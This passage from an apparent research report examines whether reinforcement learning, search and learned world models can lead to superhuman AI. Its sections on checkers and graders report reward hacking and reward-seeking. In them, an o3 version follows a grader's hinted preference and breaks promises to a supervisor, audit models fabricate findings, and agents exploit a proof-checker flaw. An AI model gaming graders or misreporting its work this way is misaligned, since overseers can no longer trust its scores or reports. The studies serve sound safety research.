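This reliability doesn't give the model ideas it never has. It would help more with long proofs and large programs made of familiar steps than with a problem that needs one new concept. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that training should treat preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate aims, because a single reward for correct answers mainly strengthens solutions that are already reliable. Preserving rare solutions also matters for search, since sampling a thousand answers helps little if they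 are all nearly the same.

### How far more training helps

Reinforcement learning does not follow the power laws of pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the success rate $R_C$ on held-out problems depends on training compute $C$. They fitted a curve that levels off:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

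$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A model that starts at 30 percent with a ceiling of 61 percent and $B = 2$ reaches 45.5 percent at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 55 percent with twice as much compute, 59 percent with four times and 60.7 percent with ten times. Training beyond that point can add only about 0.3 percentage points.

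Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The later results lay close to the extended curve, so a developer can estimate early on whether a long run is worth the money.

The ceiling, however, applies to one model trained with one recipe on one set of problems, so a single run levelling off doesn't show that the method has reached its limit. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in one test. Longer answers, larger batches of questions and a larger model also raised it, and the larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the training. Dropping questions for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong also helped.

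#### How much a model learns from each answer

Reinforcement learning also provides little information per unit of computation. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in RLVR it may write 30,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

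This has been less of a problem in practice than it sounds. Most of the information in pretraining concerns details such as names and phrasing, while the single bit in RLVR shows whether the reasoning worked. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining, and raised its AIME score fivefold. Ord's estimate is more worrying for long tasks. If an agent works for a week before anyone can check the result, that whole week of work yields only one bit.

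The small share also leaves reinforcement learning room to grow. A developer who starts by spending 3.75 percent as much on it as on pretraining can increase it about 27-fold before the two are equal. Developers used much of this room quickly. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Once the room is gone, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total budget.

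#### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress over this period is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

METR's early 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about it, estimates that time horizons doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If that pace lasted through 2027, models in early 2028 could complete tasks that take a person about six months. The post attributes the acceleration to rapid growth in reinforcement learning and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, for the budget reason given above.

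The evidence for the faster trend has some weaknesses. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which are easy to check and which developers train for heavily. Some METR staff think noise has inflated recent estimates. One commenter observes that the horizon for 80 percent success rose quickly only until o3 and then returned to its earlier slope. Models' ability to finish long tasks some of the time may therefore have improved faster than their ability to finish them reliably.

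However, Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not show the predicted slowdown by autumn 2026. Pretraining also sped up in 2026, so reinforcement learning may still have slowed. But the scores do count against forecasts that fast progress would end once further gains from reinforcement learning required much more compute.

### Transfer to tasks without a check

Under all of the definitions, superintelligence includes abilities that no program can grade, such as judgement, persuasion and choosing good research questions. RLVR leads to superintelligence only if training on checkable tasks also improves these abilities.

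DeepSeek's own results give some evidence. After R1-Zero, the company built R1 in stages and tested the model after each one. The tests included AIME and LiveCodeBench (programming), which have checkable answers, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which estimate users' preferences between answers.

| Stage | AIME | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a few thousand example conversations | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
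| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After training on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with preference rewards added | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points, while the score on one preference benchmark rose by about 6 and the score on the other fell by about 4. Preference scores rose sharply only in the last stage, when DeepSeek rewarded preferred answers directly. Those gains may be somewhat inflated, because DeepSeek built the preference data with Arena-Hard's prompt format.

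Transfer between checkable fields is easier to demonstrate. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, and its performance in both improved along predictable curves. This shows that a model can be trained on both at once, but it is far from showing that a model learns good judgement from mathematics.

Researchers disagree about how much broader transfer to expect. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which models excel at every task that someone turns into a training environment but disappoint at other tasks. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, thought progress could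 keep stalling wherever models have worse judgement or can't check their own work well enough.

If skills learned on checkable tasks don't transfer to other tasks, progress by this route would slow but not necessarily stop. Many tasks that can't be checked as a whole contain checkable parts, such as the calculations in an engineering design or the code in a scientific study. Developers can also build new checks or train a model to act as the judge. DeepSeek used learned judges for only a few hundred training steps because its model began to exploit their mistakes.

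## When the checker is wrong or missing

DeepSeek's trouble with learned judges illustrates a general objection to this route, that AI will keep improving only where it can get reliable feedback. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, observe that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy, formal and automatic, as in code, mathematics and algorithm design. If the objection is right, AI could far surpass people at proving theorems yet remain mediocre at running a company.

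A test used for feedback may contain mistakes that a model learns to exploit in training. A task such as writing an essay may have no objective test, and some work may be too advanced for any person to judge.

### How training finds errors in a score

Reward hacking means scoring well with the verifier without doing what the verifier was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose designers want a tidy house but reward it for minimising visible clutter. The robot may learn to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

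A model can learn to exploit a faulty test without any intention to cheat. Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, but one in a thousand of the programs it writes passes the tests because of a gap in them. With 16 answers per question, about one group in 63 will contain such a program. It will be the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so the group-relative update will make it much more likely. The exploit then appears in more groups, and training strengthens it again. On an easier problem, correct answers would also earn rewards, so the update would favor the exploit less.

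Training also finds flaws that are too rare for people to notice. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, so a flaw that one answer in a million exploits would have come up about five times. A developer who read a thousand of those answers would have had a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it.

Searching for the best of many candidates has a similar effect. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is then error. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 above average, but its true quality is only 1.8 above. With 10,000 candidates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. A longer search still finds a better candidate, but the winner's quality rises only half as much as its score.

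Rare but very large errors are worse. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug in the checker that gives it full marks regardless of quality, a search through ten candidates will almost never find it, and a search through 100,000 almost certainly will. The larger search then returns an answer of ordinary quality with a perfect score.

Developers can't solve this by penalising surprising answers, because some of those answers are real discoveries. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning. In one, an algorithm designed quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible. In another, a game-playing system used drugs inside the game to induce hallucinations that falsely registered as success. Both solutions were unexpected and scored highly, so developers could not distinguish the discovery from the exploit by score alone.

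Models don't need to be told to look for loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four environments with deliberate flaws, including one in which the model evaluated itself, and found that the models often learned to exploit the flaws. Even formal checking can fail. In a simulated research conference that Paglieri and colleagues ran in 2026, some AI agents exploited a flaw in a proof checker, and others objected.

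Developers can usually repair a flaw in a checker once someone notices it, so such flaws are more likely to slow progress than to end it. Repairs help less if the model has learned something more general than a single exploit.

### Models that side with their grader

OpenAI asked a partly trained version of its o3 model for a random odd number. A stray note in the input showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

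*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking when its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions.

To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

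$$\text{grader gap} = r(\text{grader favours comprehensions}) - r(\text{users favour comprehensions})$$

where $r$ is the percentage of programs that used comprehensions. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows users has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

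They then tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, but their preferences among other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

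| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A shorter account by the same group, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar result in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. It also cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Reward-seeking requires such awareness, but a model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward.

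The trend in o3 was stronger on some evaluations than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. One replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Whether it does may depend on the length and variety of the training.

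Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a model writes a million answers in training, split evenly across its environments. With ten environments, a habit that earns reward in only one of them has 100,000 chances to do so. With 10,000 environments, it has only 100. But a habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward on all million answers in both cases.

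An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold reduction in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. A toy model can't show how much variety it would take in a frontier system. But if the prediction holds, developers face a difficult choice, because they also rely on varied training to make skills transfer to new tasks.

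Reward-seeking doesn't make a model less capable. A reward-seeking model does good work when the grader is right, but problems arise when the grader is wrong or absent. High scores on safety tests also become weaker evidence of safety, since the model may behave well only when it detects that doing so earns credit. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders reward.

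### Tasks without an objective test

Essays and medical consultations have no answer key for a program to check them against, so developers need a substitute. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang et al.) classifies these substitutes by the evidence they rely on.

#### Written criteria and trained judges

A rubric replaces one vague judgement with several specific ones. For a reply to a patient, it might give five points for listing the symptoms that need emergency care, three for asking about other medicines and two for plain language. A language model checks each item, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. Baichuan M2, a medical model, trains with such rubrics and a simulated patient. But a reply can earn every point and still omit a fact the patient needed if the rubric doesn't include it. Some systems therefore revise their rubrics during training,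 which helps only if the revising model detects what the old rubric left out.

A trained judge, such as a model that predicts human preferences, can score answers that aren't on a list prepared in advance. DeepSeekMath V2, for instance, uses one to assess proofs written in ordinary language for correctness, completeness and rigour.

How the judge scores also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to look for hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted in other models. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings were or as a pass or fail. Both rewards led to hacking, in which the auditors manufactured alarming findings or stated conclusions they had not established.

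Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and for half of the training they used models with nothing to find. Haiku's score for audit quality rose to 72.7, while the larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Haiku's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the reward had not directly encouraged this.

This is good evidence that a judge's preferences can improve work that involves a lot of judgement, and it counts against the claim that learning stops without an exact test. However, the researchers had planted the behaviours, so they knew what there was to find, which isn't true of most open-ended work.

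#### Agreement and confidence

Other methods, such as training on majority agreement, need neither a judge nor a rubric. The model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the most common answer is correct, and training can push its accuracy towards 100 percent. If it is right 30 percent of the time but makes the same mistake 45 percent of the time, training pushes its accuracy towards zero.

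So agreement can make a model more reliable where its most common answer is already right, but it reinforces the model's most common mistakes. Like majority voting, it also misses correct answers that the model rarely gives.

A reward can also come from the model's confidence, such as the average probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. One measure is the pretraining loss computed on the model's own text, where a lower loss earns more reward. A wrong answer whose tokens each had a probability of 95 percent has a loss of 0.05, so it earns more than a correct answer at 60 percent, which has a loss of 0.51. Yang and colleagues stress that confidence is useful only if it correlates with correctness. Training may weaken that correlation, since a model can earn more reward just by becoming more confident in everything.

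Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, went further and let a small model grade each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Across 60 runs with the same starting model and prompts, the model drifted in different directions. Some runs ended in claims of human-like feelings and others in strings of hyphenated words. In one run, the model learned to say that its answer was a complete draft worth full marks. This was a toy experiment, and most of its prompts were about the model itself, where few answers are clearly right, but it shows that little constrains a model's behavior when its reward has no outside source.

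#### Cheap rewards and independent evidence

The methods differ in how much work they need from people and in how much their evidence depends on the model being trained.

| Source of reward | Human work for each new task | Independent evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer or tests | Write the answer or tests | Strong | Gaps in the tests |
| Rubric and AI judge | Little, if criteria are reusable | Some, from the criteria | Meeting the list but missing the point |
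| Trained judge | Little | Some, from past human judgements | Answers that only look right |
| Majority agreement | None | None | Shared mistakes |
| Model's confidence | None | None | Confident mistakes |
| Outcome in an environment | Little, once the environment exists | Strong | Unintended ways to produce the outcome |

Yang and colleagues conclude that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Asking the same judge repeatedly does not replace that evidence. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of failed attempts. Requiring three approvals would reduce this to 0.1 percent if its errors were independent, but the rate would stay at 10 percent if it misread the same screenshot in the same way every time. ZeroGUI, a system for training models to operate computers, requires unanimous approval but also withholds the model's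 own claim of success from the judge, which has to decide from the screenshots.

Checking outcomes in an environment largely avoids the trade-off. A single set of rules or working simulator can score any number of new attempts, using evidence that doesn't come from the model. But someone first has to build an environment where the outcome that matters can be observed.

### Work that people cannot judge

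Substitutes based on human judgement become less reliable as models surpass their judges. This is part of the Evaluation Problem, the lack of a fast and general test that works above the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that the feedback should give detailed numerical results and ensure that the system stays safe. Existing methods meet only some of these conditions. Human experts are slow and can't assess work far beyond their own, while a proof checker can assess superhuman proofs but nothing else. Genewein and colleagues consider the Evaluation Problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improving AI.

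One proposed answer is to have AI systems write and grade the tests. Rosu and Wang trained a small auditor model that can match a larger one at part of this work. But they also cite a benchmark on which auditing systems in use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. Genewein and colleagues accept that automation helps evaluation scale but consider generality and safety unsolved.

AI could also help people judge. In iterated amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a judge breaks a task into smaller ones that weaker models can handle. This suits a long proof, where each step is right or wrong by itself, better than a business strategy, which may fail even when every part looks sensible. Genewein and colleagues list iterated amplification only as a potential approach.

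Contests between systems have worked as a way to measure ability far above the human level. Nobody had to understand AlphaGo Zero's moves to rate it, because the rules of Go determined the winner. In a contest between two policy proposals, however, a judge has to pick the winner, so the systems would be competing to persuade the judge. Ratings are also relative, so a system can keep beating its predecessors by exploiting their particular weaknesses without improving at anything else.

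Open scientific goals, such as proving a famous conjecture or finding a better battery material, avoid both problems because nobody needs to know the answer in advance and reaching the goal is an achievement in itself. AI systems reached several such goals in mathematics in 2026, so the approach has worked where a computer can check the result. However, these goals provide a poor training signal, because a system learns nothing from a goal it never reaches. Success also doesn't show that the system can choose good research questions.

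Outside mathematics, success can also take years to confirm. Cao and Yang distinguish this delay from the deeper problem of ideas whose value no existing test can measure. The concept of entropy, for example, proved its worth through theories and technologies developed after physicists introduced it. People face this problem too, and Cao and Yang suggest that science partly overcomes it because many researchers follow their curiosity in directions that look unpromising at the time. Large numbers of AI systems could explore in the same way, but they would still have to wait to learn which ideas were worth keeping.

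## Search in environments that change

Delayed results are a bigger problem when the situation changes before they arrive. AlphaZero could look many moves ahead because the rules of chess determine what each move does and don't change during a game. A company launching a product has no fixed rules for working out what will happen, and customers' tastes change and competitors respond during the months before sales figures arrive.

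A changing environment is one whose rules, state or other actors shift or are unknown in advance, so that a plan made once goes out of date. Tree search runs into several difficulties there:

- If the rules are unknown, a program can't work out what a move leads to.
- If part of the state is hidden, as in poker, it has to consider every situation it might be in. Ten possible actions with one outcome each give 10,000 branches four actions ahead. With five possible outcomes per action, there are 6.25 million.
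- Other actors adapt. A player who finds that rock beats a particular opponent and keeps playing it will soon meet paper.
- Some actions are final. AlphaZero could lose its queen and start a new game, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't start again.

### How a plan goes stale

Suppose a warehouse robot makes one delivery a minute through one of two doors. Exactly one door is open, and each minute there is a 10 percent chance that it closes and the other opens. The robot finds out which door is open only when it arrives, and the delivery fails if it chose the closed one. At the start, it knows that the left door is open.

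The best plan it can make in advance is to go left every time. The chance that the left door is open after $t$ minutes is

$$\frac{1 + 0.8^t}{2}$$

which is 90 percent after one minute, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten. Over ten deliveries, the robot succeeds 6.8 times on average. A robot that replans, always choosing the door that was open last time, succeeds 9 times out of 10. More computation would not improve the original plan, because no better one exists. The first robot loses because it ignores new information.

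Replanning helps much less when mistakes are final. If one wrong door ended the run, both robots would have the same 35 percent chance ($0.9^{10}$) of completing all ten deliveries, because they behave identically until the doors first swap, and that swap would end both runs. To do better, a robot would have to predict the swap, perhaps by learning that the doors change at the end of a shift.

### Planning with a learned model

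A world model is a learned model that makes such predictions. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), uses three learned functions:

$$s_0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k-1}, a_k) \qquad (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into an internal state $s_0$. Given an imagined action $a_k$, $g$ predicts the reward and the next internal state. Like AlphaZero's network, $f$ returns probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the final result. The tree search then runs much as before, but uses $g$ instead of the rules.

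Training adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards and results match what happened in play, and the predicted moves match what the search recommended. The internal state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen, so it can leave out details that don't affect the decision, such as clouds drifting across the background.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. But extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its thinking time rose from a tenth of a second to ten seconds a move, as it would have if it had searched using the game's real rules. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. If so, estimates of the returns to search based on board games will be too high for less predictable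 environments.

The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use a world model to train a policy instead of searching before each move. They train the model on real experience, then train the policy on sequences the model generates. DreamerV3 (2023) learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its generated sequences were only about 15 steps long, and it used a learned estimate of the rewards that would come after them.

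Short sequences keep prediction errors from building up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, it gets 15 steps in a row right 86 percent of the time, 100 steps 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never. Errors can also grow in size. If a one-millimetre error in a robot's position grows by 10 percent a step, it reaches about 4 millimetres after 15 steps and 12 centimetres after 50. Searching for the plan with the best predicted result makes this worse because it favours plans whose results the model overestimates. Replanning limits the damage because each new observation corrects the starting point.

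Newer world models generate whole environments. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or an agent can explore at 24 frames a second. The world stays consistent for a few minutes, which is long for a video model but far too short for an agent to rehearse a task that takes a week.

Cameron (2026), in *Our Path to Superintelligence*, argues that hand-built environments limit the intelligence that can develop in them, and that learned worlds would remove this limit. He compares a fixed environment to a world where a civilisation could never invent an energy source beyond fire. PROWL-1, a system at his company, Odyssey, trains an agent to find situations where a world model's predictions fail. Those failures become training data for the model, and the agent then has to look for harder ones.

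This is a sensible way to find a model's errors if the real environment is available for comparison. It is weaker evidence that the ceiling is gone. The essay, by a company that builds world models, reports no measured gain in the agents' general ability.

*Grounded Scaling* is more sceptical of simulated worlds. It accepts that simulation has produced policies for robot hands and four-legged robots that worked on real machines. But a simulator can generate only the situations that its physics and library of objects allow, and developers discover its mistakes only in costly real trials. A learned world may be richer than a hand-built one, but its mistakes are just as hard to find without real trials.

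### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A system can also adapt during a task while its parameters stay fixed. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team showed this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) by training an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with about $10^{40}$ possible tasks, with varying goals and rules for combining objects. The agent had several trials at each task and kept its memory between trials, so an experiment that used up the first trial could help it succeed in the second.

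No agent could memorise solutions to that many tasks, so training rewarded a general procedure of trying things out, remembering what happened and using it. The agent improved on new tasks within a few trials, about as quickly as people did. But the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would adapt to a different kind of world.

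ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability in language models. ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March as a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions or stated goals. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People could solve every game, while frontier AI scored 0.26 percent. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found three common failures in 160 replays. In one, a model correctly identified the immediate effect of an action but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

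Part of the problem was memory. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it also kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories instead of dropping them. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

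ARC Prize now also reports results with a "provider adapter", which allows this kind of memory. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The leaderboard doesn't label the set-up used for Claude's higher score, but its figures for the other models match their adapter runs.

| Model (2026) | Standard test | With provider adapter |
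|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Even on the standard test, the best score rose from under 1 percent in May to 62.7 percent in September, so the low spring scores didn't mean that language models can't learn unfamiliar rules.

GPT-6 Astra did this largely by writing its own world models. It kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze game to find paths, handle combat, predict the guards' movements and check its predictions against what happened. Several outside entries use the same approach. One, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history of the game before the agent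 uses another move on it.

A model written as code has an advantage over a learned one in such games. If its rule is exactly right, the model's predictions don't drift, however long the plan.

The games also measure how much experience a system needs. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Thinking more between moves also lowered the total cost of the standard test, presumably because Astra wasted fewer moves. It scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7 percent for about $26,000 at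 maximum effort.

ARC-AGI-3 tests only some of the difficulties of a changing environment. Players don't know the rules at first, but the rules are deterministic and each game has a definite end. What a player learns about a game stays true. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well these models handle drifting conditions or rivals who respond to them.

### Learning after release

The Adaptive Agent's memory and Astra's reasoning last only as long as the task. A released model's parameters normally stay frozen, so it can carry into the next session only what it or its users wrote down. Notes work well for facts and rules but badly for skills, just as reading about how to ride a bicycle doesn't enable someone to ride one. Notes also take up room, and an agent that produces 50,000 tokens of observations and reasoning an hour would fill a million-token memory in 20 hours. It would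 then have to summarise and lose detail.

Continual learning means updating a model's parameters after deployment. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys older skills. For example, a model with a single parameter $w$ might predict $wx$. If one task needs $w = 2$ and a later one needs $w = 5$, training on the later task destroys the first skill. A large network can hold both skills, but ordinary training changes whatever parameters reduce the current error, including those that older skills depend on. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, as does storing new knowledge in small added modules.

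Models that keep learning after deployment face obstacles besides forgetting. User feedback is unreliable, and a model that learns from every answer users accept will also learn from the wrong ones. A model that changes every day is no longer the one that safety testers examined.

Frequent releases partly make up for frozen parameters. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in September, and GPT-6.2 in November. If developers train each version on what agents encountered while using the previous one, the series learns from deployment even though no single model does. This would work for knowledge that many users need, but it would not help much with one firm's private procedures or with prices a supplier changed this morning.

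### Varied goals and reliable responses

A changing environment makes a task harder, but it may also produce more general abilities. An agent can memorise a solution if the problem is always the same, but when the problem keeps changing, it does better if it learns something it can reuse.

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, tested a version of this idea with simulated evolution. They counted the generations that random starting populations needed to reach a goal. In some cases, populations whose goal kept changing needed far fewer generations than populations with a fixed goal.

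The speedup was greatest when successive goals shared the same subproblems. For example, a logic circuit might have to report whether $x$ differs from $y$ AND $w$ differs from $z$, and later the same with OR in place of AND. The Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals* reports a large speedup from repeatedly swapping AND and OR in this way. Switching favours modular designs because a circuit with a separate part for each comparison can meet the new goal by changing only the part that combines their results, whereas a tangled circuit may need rebuilding.

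Kashtan and colleagues also found larger speedups for harder goals. They suggest that changing goals push a population away from local maxima, which are designs that no small change can improve. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later derived a possible mechanism mathematically, which makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of the simulations.

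In *Facilitated Variation*, a follow-up study, the evolved genomes carried information about past goals, but this prepared them only for new goals related to the old ones. Logic circuits are also very different from language models. The Adaptive Agent is more relevant evidence, but it is also limited to related tasks. Varied training seems to produce generality within a family of tasks, and nobody knows how much real-world work falls into the families that developers can build.

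*Grounded Scaling*, by two researchers at Alibaba, argues that agents gain most from deterministic environments, meaning ones that respond within a known time and give consistent, relevant responses that can be independently confirmed. Websites built for people often shuffle search results, personalise prices or respond slowly. A person can tolerate this, but for an agent the failures compound with each step. A six-step purchase, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery, succeeds 53 percent of the time if each step has a 90 percent chance of success, and 26 percent of the time if each step has an 80 percent chance.

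This assumes that the agent never tries again. With up to $r$ attempts at each of $k$ steps, the chance becomes

$$\left[1 - (1-\delta)^r\right]^k$$

Allowing two attempts per step raises the success rate of the six-step purchase from 53 to 94 percent. The paper argues that time, cost and rate limits restrict retries. But at $\delta = 0.9$, each extra attempt allows a chain ten times as long for about the same overall reliability, so five attempts per step would complete 10,000 steps about 90 percent of the time. The exponential decline is therefore serious mainly for failures such as paying the wrong supplier, where the agent can't detect the failure, can't repeat the step, or keeps failing for the same reason.

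The paper also claims that making environments reliable has exponential returns, while making models more robust has at best linear ones. That doesn't follow from the formula. A step succeeds only if neither the environment nor the model fails, so improving either one compounds over the chain in the same way.

Long computer tasks give some support to both views. *Grounded Scaling* cites tests from 2024 in which success rates were far lower over many steps than in single exchanges. In one of them, τ-bench, agents served simulated customers, and GPT-4o succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Agents have since become much better at recovering from errors. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Work with so many steps would be hopeless if mistakes couldn't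 be corrected. But the environment was also very dependable, because a compiler normally gives the same response to the same code.

The two arguments are compatible if the variety of tasks is considered separately from the reliability of responses. ARC-AGI-3 games differ widely, but each responds consistently to the player. Varied tasks with consistent responses would probably suit training too, although an agent that has practised only on these may do badly where responses are inconsistent.

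### Robots

In physical work, objects also slip, things break, and cameras show only part of the scene. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

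GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The models could evidently apply what they learned in five practice runs to new rooms, but for some kinds of handling they had learned nothing that worked.

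Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier valid attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which evaluates robot systems, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground still counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

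How a model is connected to the robot makes a large difference. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

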